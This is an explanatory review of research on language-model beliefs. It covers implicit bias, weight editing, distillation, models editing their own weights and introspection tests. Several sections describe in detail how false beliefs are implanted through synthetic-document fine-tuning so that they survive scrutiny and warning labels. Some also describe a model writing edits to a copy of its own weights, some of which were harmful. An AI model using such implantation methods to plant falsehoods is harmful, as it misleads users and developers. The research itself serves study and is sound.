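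Models do better when they only have to keep a fact to themselves. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models play game characters who could not hear or understand something in the prompt. For example, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse, and a companion asks what the speakers said. To allow for lucky guesses, Zhang paired each scene with a twin that had a different object and place:

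$$\text{net use} = \text{share naming this scene's fact} - \text{share naming the twin's fact}$$

Across 11 open models, net use was 67 percentage points for speech in an unknown language, and 68 points in the scenes where the models had correctly said, when asked separately, that the character could not understand. But five of six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, stayed at or below 9 points in the main tests. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, fell from 26 to 3 points with more reasoning. The loan decision probably differs because a model can check whether its reply mentions the warehouse, but it cannot tell from the word "yes" how much gender contributed to that answer.

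Even this control can be fragile. One open model, Gemma 4 31B, went from 0 to 62 points in one test when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene description. Giving the models only what the character could observe stopped the leaks.

Blinding a model to an input requires someone to know which input matters and to separate it from the question. Nobody can hide the company's name when a user asks whether to invest in Anthropic, and Betley and colleagues suspect that values influence such answers too. Blinding also leaves the tendency in the weights, where it can still affect the model's answer to the next prompt that includes the information.

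### Stereotypes that models reject when asked

Researchers studying social bias distinguish *explicit* bias, which a model shows when asked directly about a group, from *implicit* bias, which appears in its associations or choices. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, compared the two using the same sentences. For the implicit test, a model had to fill two gaps in a sentence linking one gap to "career" and the other to "family", choosing from ten names, five for each gender. For the explicit test, it rated its agreement with a sentence that stated the stereotype openly. These are the percentages of stereotyped responses for two of the six models:

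| Stereotype | GPT-4o, choices | GPT-4o, agreement | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, choices | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and career, women and family | 81% | 14% | 89% | 21% |
| Gender and occupation | 97% | 26% | 95% | 55% |
| Men and science, women and arts | 79% | 1% | 66% | 14% |
| White and positive, Black and negative | 37% | 1% | 32% | 1% |

The explicit and implicit results differ widely, but only the explicit test let a model answer "neutral", which counted as no stereotype. A model filling in the blanks of the implicit test at random would give the stereotyped pair 28% of the time, so the race results are close to chance, while the gender results are far above it.

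Zhao and colleagues also trained two small Llama models on human preferences for harmless replies. The models' agreement with the stereotypes fell sharply, almost to zero in the larger model, but they made stereotyped choices about as often as before. The training reduced the models' endorsement of stereotypes more than their stereotyped associations.

In *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) tested GPT-4o for stereotypes by having it invent characters of a given gender, race or political outlook, then decide as each character whether to do things such as join a protest or evacuate before a flood. Decisions differed significantly between groups in 11 of 12 combinations of group and scenario. In the protest scenario, for example, 99 of 100 Asian characters obeyed an official warning to stay away, while no Black or Native American character did. When the researchers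 described a person's decision and asked GPT-4o directly which group that person probably belonged to, its answers showed significant bias in only one of the 12 combinations.

However, GPT-4o was portraying other people, and some real groups do behave differently on average. The researchers found enough published evidence to check six of the model's group differences, and all six were in the same direction. The model seems to have exaggerated them. It was also inconsistent, because most characters with a specified gender evacuated but nearly all those described as conservative stayed, even though real conservatives also have a gender.

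### What reasoning and self-questioning change

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether reasoning before answering weakens such associations. They used a word association test in which a model attaches one of two labels, such as "Ben" or "Julia", to each word in a list about careers and families. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of stereotyped pairings in the two categories, the score is

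$$s = p_1 + p_2 - 1$$

A score of 1 means that every pairing fits the stereotype, and 0 means no overall bias. The averages over 15 stereotypes were:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the more informative of the two large reductions because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model, whereas for OpenAI they had to compare two different models. Across all the models, bias fell most for associations between race and guilt and between gender and career. It hardly changed for skin tone or body weight, perhaps because words like "dark" and "thin" also have many uses unrelated to people.

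Apsel and Jones then tested words such as "cause" and "restore", which are neutral in meaning, although people more often write about causing bad things and restoring good ones. Reasoning made no significant difference to these associations in any model, so it doesn't seem to weaken learned associations in general. One explanation is that reasoning brings in norms from the model's training, which cover race and gender but not the word "cause". If so, reasoning would do little to reduce an influence that nobody had trained the model to regard as a bias.

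A user can also ask a model to examine its response after it answers. Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, asked ChatGPT to attach "Sara" or "John" to 14 words. It attached Sara to all seven words about home and family and John to all seven about work. When Hills asked "Could you be wrong?", it replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes and offered to revise the list. Hills got similar results in more than ten runs and concluded that the model can recognise its own biases.

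But by then the list was in the model's context, and any reader could have seen the pattern. Hills did not measure whether later answers changed. Asking the same question after an evenly mixed list would be a useful control. The prompt could still help with a task like this one, where the model can see the full extent of the bias and could redo the list, but a single loan decision shows no such pattern.

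### Whether association tests measure beliefs

These experiments are based on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words, on the theory that faster responses reveal automatic associations. Psychologists dispute what the test measures even in people. Language models have no comparable reaction times, so *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) advises readers to treat a model's scores as explicit associations between words, not unconscious attitudes. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, add that an indirect question does not necessarily measure an implicit attitude, even in people. They argue that for models, "implicit" and "explicit" mainly describe how a question is asked.

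A model that must assign "Sara" or "John" to every word may interpret the task as a request for the conventional pairings. Knowing that a culture associates careers with men is different from believing that men are better suited to them.

Some evidence suggests that the associations matter outside the test. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) cites an adapted association test whose scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models later wrote. But that test concerned feelings towards neutral words, so it provides little evidence of how a model would treat a job applicant.

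An association alone is not a belief in the functional sense. Christian and Mazor's comparison is better evidence of an influence, because it changes only the race and gender of the person the model is making a decision about. But it doesn't show that the influence is a belief, since both models tended to favour Black applicants, which could result from training against discrimination as easily as from a belief about what those applicants are like.

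## Why beliefs stored in the weights survive a spoken correction, and what changes them

Suppose a model answers "New York" whenever anyone asks where Hillary Clinton was born, because the error is stored in its weights. A user's correction lasts only for the conversation, so removing the error requires changing the weights. This isn't easy, because no single weight holds the sentence "Clinton was born in New York".

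### How one claim is spread over many weights

A model's layers contain large matrices of weights, and almost every weight helps compute almost every answer. A belief stored in these weights is *distributed*, meaning that many weights contribute to one claim and each of them also contributes to many others.

Some methods for editing a model directly treat a matrix as a lookup table. Slocum and colleagues describe how one of them, AlphaEdit, takes the activations at the subject of a sentence ("Hillary Clinton") as a key and changes the matrix so that this key returns a new object ("Chicago"). A simplified version shows why the change may not reach everything that depends on the claim. Let $k$ be the activations that enter the matrix $W$ at "Hillary Clinton was born in", and let $v$ be an output that would lead the model to write "Chicago". The smallest change that makes the matrix return $v$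 is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

Any other text, with activations $k'$, then receives the same correction multiplied by

$$s = \frac{k^\top k'}{k^\top k}$$

This is 1 for the original sentence and 0 for a text whose activations have nothing in common with it. The values of $s$ below are made up.

| Text | Relation to the edited claim | $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| "Hillary Clinton's birthplace is" | Paraphrase | 0.9 |
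| "Were both candidates in 2016 native New Yorkers?" | Implication | 0.2 |
| "Name a First Lady born in Chicago" | Reversed question | 0.05 |
| "Donald Trump was born in" | Separate claim | 0.3 |

The answer to the paraphrased question shifts by nearly the full correction. The answer to the implied question shifts by only a fifth of it, which may be too little to change the answer. The model could still answer correctly if it recalls Clinton's birthplace while working out the answer, but if articles in its training data called 2016 a contest between two New Yorkers, it may have learned the wrong answer separately. The reversed question starts from Chicago instead of Clinton, so the edit barely changes its answer. Models do worse on Yang and Jia's Celebrity questions than on the same questions reversed, which suggests that they store the two directions of a fact at least partly separately.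 The answer about Trump also shifts towards Chicago, although the correction was only about Clinton.

### What a corrected belief should change

Judging an edit to a model's beliefs requires deciding which of its other answers should change too. Hase and colleagues argue that there is often no way to decide this. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian or both from a third country, and philosophers have no accepted way to choose between such possibilities. Learning that something is false often raises the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the new home could be in many places. A model that withdraws a badly supported belief without finding a better one also faces this problem, because the withdrawal doesn't settle how it should now answer questions that depended on the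 belief.

The implications of a correction also depend on the model's other beliefs. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether all ravens are black. Someone who has seen every object in the world except one, and found every raven black, can conclude that all ravens are black if the last object is a green apple. The same apple is almost no evidence for someone with billions of objects still to see. Two reasoners can therefore rightly draw different conclusions from the same observation, so an odd answer from an edited model may reflect an odd background belief rather than a failed edit.

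Edits also come without a source or evidence. A typical request only pairs an input, "The Space Needle is in", with an output, "London". A user who corrects a model in conversation can say how they know, and the model can weigh that. An edit lacks this information, which would help determine how far the correction should spread.

It is also unclear whether models have beliefs that an edit could revise. If a model is more like a database, it has no aim of keeping its contents consistent, and whoever built it is responsible for any contradictions. Even if a model holds beliefs, its training may not have taught it to revise them. It learned to predict a fixed body of text, and later training rewarded truthful replies against a fixed set of human labels, so neither stage required it to absorb new facts over time. Training it for a few more steps to predict "Clinton was born in Chicago" need not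 cause it to revise its beliefs. Hase and colleagues note some evidence to the contrary from experiments in which models learned more from training sources that had proved informative, an ability that would be useful for revising beliefs.

They also point out that most editing experiments turn true answers into false ones, even though Hase's earlier work found it easier to introduce an error than to correct one. Success in these experiments is therefore weak evidence that the same method could correct an error.

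### A test against a Bayesian reasoner

Hase and colleagues avoided the dispute over consequences by building a small world in which they could calculate them. They took people, places and other entities from the database Wikidata and generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about them, with some properties depending on others. Where a person studied, for example, affected their likely occupation. They trained a small model with 83 million weights on these sentences until it had memorised over 90% of the 100,000 facts. Separately, they fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences by counting. It gives a person's probable occupation as

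$$P(\text{occupation}) = \sum_{\text{school}} P(\text{occupation} \mid \text{school})\; P(\text{school})$$

When new evidence moves the probability to a different school, the formula gives the new probability of each occupation.

The researchers then edited the language model by fine-tuning it on single sentences. In one case they changed the writer Grace Stone Coates's place of education to San Salvador University, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new university but did not infer the new occupation. It did not even accept the statement that the new sentence "is true". The table shows how often the model agreed with the Bayesian answer after edits that should have changed a dependent answer like this one.

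| Answer tested | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The dependent fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| The same kind of fact about another subject | 91% | 90% |
| The dependent fact about another subject | 98% | 98% |

Like a narrow change to a lookup table, the edit corrected the targeted sentence and left other subjects unchanged, but it carried over to almost none of that sentence's implications.

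A model this small is a poor guide to how a large one would respond, as the researchers acknowledge. It had also learned to repeat sentences containing "not" and "and" without learning what these words mean, so it broke the rules of logic before anyone edited it. But its failure to make inferences about occupations is harder to explain by these limitations, because the training sentences contained the pattern linking occupations to schools.

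### Implanting a belief with thousands of documents

Slocum and colleagues studied how to change a model's belief together with its consequences. They used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model on many generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world where it is true, including supporting evidence and implications. Another model turned this description into 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, which helped stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated answers.

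They compared this with the prompts described earlier and with AlphaEdit, for which they split each description into single-sentence edits. The 24 false claims fell into four groups:

- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries
- believable events from before then, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour
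- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself with methane from the air
- blatant errors, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square

The researchers measured what they call *belief depth*, which has three parts. The first is whether the model uses the claim in related tasks and reasoning. Prompting and synthetic documents did well, except that models used the blatant errors less in practical tasks. AlphaEdit did badly, often implanting one aspect of a claim without the rest. Generating more edits for each sentence did not help.

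The second part is resistance to scrutiny and challenge. Beliefs implanted with AlphaEdit failed this test, as the prompted ones had, and only those learned from documents mostly passed. Another model judged which version of the facts each response supported, and the researchers dropped ambiguous responses, so these results may understate how often a model wavered.

The third part is whether the model's activations represent the implanted claim as they would a true one. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements marked most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, whether the claims were implanted through prompts or documents. The prompted models still dropped their claims under pressure, so the probe marking a claim as true does not show that the belief will last.

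A stricter test looked for any direction in the activations that separated implanted falsehoods from true claims. The researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in Llama 3.1 8B and included 20 more topics about which they implanted nothing. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the false claims, but none of those about events after the training data ends and only two of the five about believable earlier events.

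The probes found that prompted claims have distinct representations, but this doesn't establish that the model "knows" the claims are false, although the paper's introduction says it does. As the researchers say later in the paper, a model can represent a claim differently without disbelieving it. One of their stricter probes partly detected how "normal" a text seemed, perhaps because the generated documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

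### Why variety matters more than the size of the change

Slocum and colleagues varied the number of document types while keeping the total at 40,000 documents. More variety hardly affected the model's answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in indirect ones. With the least variety, when the documents only paraphrased the description, the model could repeat the claim but used it much less in other reasoning. We would expect this if related claims are partly stored separately, because a recipe, a safety manual and a repair bill for an oven each train a different set of answers, while paraphrases keep training the same set.

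The size of the change to the weights seems to matter less. The formula for $W'$ above describes a *rank-one* change, the simplest kind a matrix can undergo. Hase and colleagues' edits were also rank-one, and the edited beliefs carried over to almost none of their consequences. But when Slocum and colleagues restricted training to rank-one changes, the model still adopted the beliefs if it went through the documents ten times. The models differed enormously in size, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that single-sentence edits fail more because they lack varied examples than because the change to the weights is too small.

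The amount of training text also matters. The implanted beliefs usually began to appear after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. How likely the model already thought a claim was accounted for about 60% of the variation in success on most measures, but attributing the documents to famous institutions instead of invented ones made no real difference. If correcting a belief takes as much text as implanting one, a single apology is unlikely to change it, even if a developer includes that apology in the next round of training.

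### Telling the model that its belief is false

The researchers told the fine-tuned models that their recent training had included something false, and that they should answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered belief in the implanted claims only slightly. However, the instruction did not say which claim was false, so a model could accept it and still have no reason to doubt the oven temperature it had been trained to believe.

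In other tests, the models had to find the errors in a passage containing their implanted claim. They usually missed the claim unless it was one of the least plausible. When a second model pointed out contradictions that followed from the claim, the fine-tuned models often argued back, using details from the invented world in their training documents.

The model trained on the false law of gravity came closest to admitting an error and keeping it. It could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, but it used the law when solving physics problems. This shows that a model can reject a claim when asked to check it and still rely on it when asked to use it. The two tests were separate, so they don't show what the model would do if given a problem right after criticising the law.

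Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3 32B and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, with instructions to consider contradictions and how reliable its knowledge was. The extra reasoning did not consistently reduce belief in the claims. In one response the model wrote that 350°F is the common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F. Models switched between the true and false claims while reasoning in at most 10% of cases, and on the more plausible claims they more often switched from the true claim to the false one.

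Warnings given during training were no more effective. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version listed which parts were false. The notices weakened belief only in the blatantly false claims. When asked, the models easily recognised that such documents were untrustworthy, but they did not use this ability to block the learning.

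One explanation is that fine-tuning rewards a model for predicting the document, and the notice does not change the text that follows it. The weights shift towards "450°F" even if the model could have judged the sentence false. The researchers did prevent the belief when they instead trained the model on conversations in which a system prompt listed the false claims, labelled them false and instructed the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed the prompt, the model no longer endorsed the claims. They suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

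This raises the possibility that document training also teaches a role. Smith and colleagues warn that researchers cannot assume a model really holds an implanted belief, because implanted beliefs are as hard to distinguish from role-play as any others. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against role-play in the models they trained. A model that they only told to pretend gave the false answers to simple questions but dropped them when told to scrutinise its reasoning, whereas the document-trained models mostly kept theirs.

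### Training a model to believe its prompt

Beliefs produced by ordinary prompts are easy to dislodge, but the weights also determine how a model treats a prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe any claim placed between certain tags. They generated about 10,000 false claims, with 200 to 500 documents for each, and fine-tuned Qwen3 8B to produce each document when given the matching claim in the tags. They then tested the model on claims left out of the training data.

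Their *belief rate* is the share of responses that act on the claim without naming the prompt as its source. The original model scored 0.09 on simple questions, largely because it almost always named the prompt as the source when it went along with a claim. The rate was 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. On questions about causes and rough estimates, the trained model came close to models the researchers had fine-tuned separately on documents about each claim.

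The difference appeared in a test where the user asked the model whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources contradicted it. The model maintained its claims more often than the original model did, but less often than the models with a claim trained into their weights. Further training that rewarded the model for not citing the prompt narrowed this gap but did not close it.

The researchers also looked for signs of disbelief with a *Jacobian lens*, which translates activations from the middle of a model into the words they point towards. When the original model processed answers that assumed a false claim from its prompt, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up often. In the trained model, they came up about as rarely as for true claims. Yet the trained model still gave in to objections more readily than models with the claim in their weights, so the lack of visible disbelief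 did not mean that its belief was firm. Its weights presumably still held the true version, which a user's objection could bring back.

A high belief rate after the reward training may reflect a habit of not mentioning the prompt, because the training optimised nearly the same quantity that the rate measures, as Sutradhar and Roger stress. The lens might also be less accurate on the retrained models, because the researchers fitted it on the original model.

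### Beliefs that the training text never states

The documents in these studies stated the false claim outright. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tested whether a model would acquire a belief from text that expressed it without stating it. They drew on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a core belief about oneself, such as being incapable, shapes what a person immediately thinks, how they cope, what they remember and how they explain events.

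1. They chose six core beliefs in opposite pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable.
2. GPT-4o wrote 343 short reactions from each belief to everyday situations such as a late bus. Words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of them.
3. They fine-tuned ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion weights, on the reactions from one belief at a time.
4. They tested the models on new situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. The model's "choice" was the reply to which it gave the highest probability per token. Clinicians who did not know the intended beliefs identified them correctly for 79.5% of the replies.

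The analysis used only types of questions that were absent from the training, such as what the person would do or why an event had happened. In every model, the share of choices that matched the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points from 16.7%, the level of chance.

Several controls tested simpler explanations. Models trained on neutral reactions to the same situations did not show the shift. The effect was stronger when the wording resembled the training text, but answers still shifted by 15 points on the third of questions where the resemblance gave the least advantage. Training on reactions that made the belief hard to guess had a smaller overall effect, but the same proportion of it carried over to other questions. When models chose a belief with the same tone as the trained one, they chose the trained belief itself 46% to 52% of the time, compared with 33% for an even split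 between the three beliefs, so they had not simply become gloomier or more cheerful. Training on "unlovable" was the exception, because it raised choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable".

The training also changed behaviour on unrelated tasks. Models trained to believe they were incapable answered "I don't know" to factual questions more often than those trained to believe they were capable. On questions that both could answer correctly, the "incapable" models gave that response about three to six times as often. When the researchers removed the "I don't know" option, both versions got about the same number of questions right, so the training had not removed the knowledge. The researchers predicted this effect before testing it, and it appeared in all five sets of models. But the test compares models trained on opposite beliefs, so part of the gap may come from the "capable"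 models being too ready to answer.

Wu and colleagues report one result that weakens the claim that the models had acquired a belief. Some replies may have become more probable whatever the question. When the researchers corrected for this in Llama 3.1 8B by subtracting each reply's score after a neutral opening, the shift fell from about 22 points to 6 and no longer favoured the trained belief over others of the same tone. A person's belief that they are incapable should matter more when they face a test than when a friend cancels dinner, but the models' version hardly depended on the situation. It may be closer to a general tendency towards certain self-descriptions, though it still affects what the model will answer.

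The size of the shift also depended on how the text presented the reactions. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 22 points when the reactions were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were another person's reported thoughts, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. Putting the belief in the prompt, without any training, also reproduced most of the changes in behaviour. The researchers did not test whether evidence against a belief would remove it. A user who wanted to try would have trouble finding a statement to correct, because the model may never have said it was incapable.

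### Training a correction into the weights

A developer who wants a conversation's correction to last can use *context distillation*, which trains a model to answer without a piece of context as it would have answered with it. *Self-distillation* does this with one model in two roles. The teacher reads the correction $c$ and the question $x$, and the student reads only the question. Training reduces the distance between their predictions at each token of an answer $y$, typically with a loss of the form

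$$L(\theta) = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, with 0 meaning identical. In the Clinton case, the teacher has her biography in its context and puts a high probability on "Chicago". The student's weights shift until it does so without the biography. In the version that *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes, the student writes the answers used for training, so it learns on the kind of text it will produce later.

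Distillation has an advantage over single-sentence edits because nobody has to list the consequences of a changed belief in advance. If the training questions include the one about the 2016 candidates, the teacher can infer the answer from the biography, and the student learns the result. Someone still has to choose the questions, though, and the student will copy any inference the teacher gets wrong.

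The text given to the teacher makes a large difference. In an experiment on learning new facts from articles, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports 89% accuracy by a strict standard when the teacher was given both the article and the answer, and 75% when it was given only the article. An acknowledgement consisting only of "I had no good reason for that" contains neither, so it would give the teacher little to teach.

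The form of the correction also matters. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared a teacher that read a complete model solution with one that read a criticism of each step in the student's own reasoning. The model solution pushed the student to change almost every token, even in correct steps, because another derivation uses different words throughout. The step-by-step criticism affected mainly the tokens where the reasoning had failed. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) applies the same idea by using feedback from an interaction to find the critical passages, rewriting them and training only on those.

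In these methods the criticism can come from a person, a failed software test, another model or the model itself. In one procedure in *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026), the student writes feedback on its own response, and the teacher reads that feedback while correcting the response. This is the most direct route from a model's acknowledgement of an error to its weights, because the acknowledgement determines how training changes them. But the procedure doesn't ensure that the feedback is correct, so a model that wrongly apologised for a correct answer would supply a wrong correction. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of self-distillation, describes one safeguard, a method called GATES that samples the teacher's reasoning several times and learns from what the samples agree on.

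A developer could also train a model to write the acknowledgements. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) fine-tunes agents on retrospective comments about their attempts. Later attempts start without the comments in context, so any improvement must come from the weights. Wu and colleagues' results suggest a risk in training on first-person admissions of failure. Hundreds of sentences like "I answered without good reason" might teach a model to distrust answers it knows, as well as those it got wrong. This is a guess, because their study used everyday events rather than factual mistakes.

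### When the model makes the edit

A model with access to the weights could choose the new values itself instead of relying on training. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), a strong model edits another model's weights to reproduce the effect of a prompt. Some of the edited models did about as well with no examples in their prompt as the originals did with eight.

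Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, had Qwen3.5 27B do this to its own weights. The editing session works on a copy:

1. The model receives its marked answers to practice maths problems and a summary of how it fails.
2. It writes code that can read and replace weights in the copy. The software blocks ordinary training.
3. It can ask for up to 20 test runs, for example to have the original and the edited copy answer the same problems with the same random seeds.
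4. It submits the edit or withdraws it.

The weights that run the session do not change during it. A model that diagnoses a fault in its own weights early on still has that fault when it submits the repair, and only a later conversation with the edited copy would be different.

In one session, the summary showed that about 80% of the answers ran out of tokens, while 96% of the finished ones were correct. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound but did not stop in time. It compared its activations on finished and unfinished answers, computed a direction $u$ that separated them, and tried to weaken that direction in late layers. Its tests showed that this made things worse. After more failures it moved to layer 8 and removed 5% of the direction from the layer's two output matrices:

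$$W' = W - 0.05\,uu^\top W$$

This raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%. In a second version of the experiment, the software also checked each edit on practice problems that the model could not see. The model withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions. The best of the three edits it submitted raised accuracy by 6.6 points. That edit increased one setting by the same amount in many layers, so the model left fewer answers unfinished.

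Fan and colleagues describe a model that keeps improving over the eight sessions. The gains did not build on each other, because each session started from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. Of the smaller models in the same family, the 2B made no edit, and the 4B and 9B added random noise that left them unable to solve the problems. The 4B withdrew its edits, but the 9B submitted one that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

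The 27B model also partly repaired a copy of itself in which the researchers had overwritten eight rows of one matrix with noise. It found the damaged matrix and limited the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices. This raised accuracy from zero to 33%, while the original scored 58.5%. Changing only the damaged matrix in the same way would have raised accuracy to 55%. An undamaged model did the diagnosis, so this is closer to one model repairing another than to a faulty model repairing itself.

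These edits changed when answers stopped or undid damage that had spoiled nearly all of them, but none removed a false belief. They show that a model's account of its own fault can guide a lasting change, provided that tests decide whether to keep it. Tests are needed because several of the model's confident early diagnoses led to harmful edits. For maths problems, an answer key makes such tests easy. A developer could also write a key for Clinton's birthplace and its obvious consequences. But if the model had only withdrawn "New York" without learning where she was born, the developer would face the problem that Hase and colleagues raised, because nobody could say what most of the answers should be.

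## Whether a model can tell that its own belief has changed

Suppose the user pastes in Clinton's biography and the model writes, "I have revised that belief because of the biography." This report is accurate only if the model used to treat "Clinton was born in New York" as true, no longer does, and changed because of the biography. But the transcript already contains the wrong answer, the biography and the new answer, so the model could write the sentence without any access to its earlier or later state, and another model could write it after reading the same transcript.

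We can learn more from the model's report than from the transcript only if we have evidence that the report depends on what happened inside the model. Research on *introspection* in language models looks for this dependence, though mostly in states much simpler than beliefs.

### What makes a report introspective

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for a model's report about its own state. The report must be accurate. It must be *grounded*, meaning that the state causes the report, so a different state would have produced a different report. This influence must be *internal*, so it can't pass through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the state as its own before describing it. A model could fail this last criterion if a researcher stimulated its neurons for "love" and asked what it was thinking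 about. It might write "I am thinking about" and then "love" only because that word had become likely. Lindsey does not directly demonstrate that models meet this criterion.

A report can be accurate without being grounded. A model that calls itself a transformer-based language model is right, but may just be repeating a phrase from its training. In the Clinton case, a model may correctly report a change of mind that it worked out from the transcript, like someone who learns from an old diary what they used to think.

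A stricter requirement is that the model have *privileged access*, an advantage over an outside observer who has the same text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as having this access to a quantity if the observer can't reliably recover it but the model can, because its internal states encode it. The paper describes an experiment in which Song and colleagues (2025) asked a model to judge its own temperature (its randomness setting). The model generally reported a high temperature when asked to write a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked to write a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. A different model could judge the temperature just as well from the same text.

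A model without privileged access to its own beliefs can still correctly report that it changed its mind, but a careful reader of the conversation could reach the same conclusion without the report.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

Researchers can test whether a report is grounded by changing the model's state themselves. Lindsey did this with several versions of Claude, using a form of steering called *concept injection*:

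1. He obtained a vector for a concept, such as "dust", by subtracting the model's average activations after "Tell me about" and other words from those after "Tell me about dust".
2. He told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one.
3. In some trials, he added the vector to the activations while the model processed the question and wrote its answer. In others, he added nothing.
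4. He counted a success only if the model said it noticed a thought before mentioning the concept, and then identified the concept correctly. This ruled out answers that the model could have inferred from its own words.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injected thought, it never reported one. The same vectors did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they weren't just making it agreeable. But when Lindsey left out the explanation and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the concept.

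In one failed trial, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean" into a model, which denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. A model might similarly deny that a belief had changed while the rest of its answer showed that it had. Lindsey calls the ability to detect such changes "highly unreliable" and warns that models may invent details, such as how a thought feels. He also notes that the procedure is unlike anything models encounter in ordinary use, and he does not claim that they have experiences.

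Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing a model's report about its past state. He asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote the answer himself, such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that. Models usually called the word an accident. When he added the vector for "bread" to the activations on the earlier sentence, Claude Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often. Adding the vector after the answer had no such effect, so the model's account seems to have depended on its state before the answer. But the model also made up an explanation for why bread had come to mind. Even if a model's report of an earlier state is based on that state, the reason it gives may be false.

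### Whether the model detects a change or something odd

In Lindsey's main experiment, the statements "someone has altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separates the two by adding trials in which only the prompt was strange. In these trials, the researchers left the activations alone but told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say was related to that concept.

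Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B behaved like Claude when they only had to distinguish ordinary trials from injected ones, but they also often classified the strange prompts as injected thoughts. When Singh and colleagues added manipulated text as a possible answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported no intervention. They conclude that the models' reports of injected thoughts could come from a general sensitivity to anything irregular. They could not run the test on Lindsey's models because researchers outside Anthropic cannot access those models' activations.

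A model that confuses the two kinds of intervention could still be introspecting. As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, a system might represent its own state correctly without knowing what caused it. But a model that says a biography changed its mind is also making a claim about the cause.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, separate detecting a concept from identifying it. In their experiments, the model seems to have guessed the concept only after detection, as a result of continued steering. Lindsey found something similar with strong random vectors, which made Claude Opus 4.1 report an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials. The words it claimed to notice, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern. A model could likewise detect that something had changed and then guess which belief it was.

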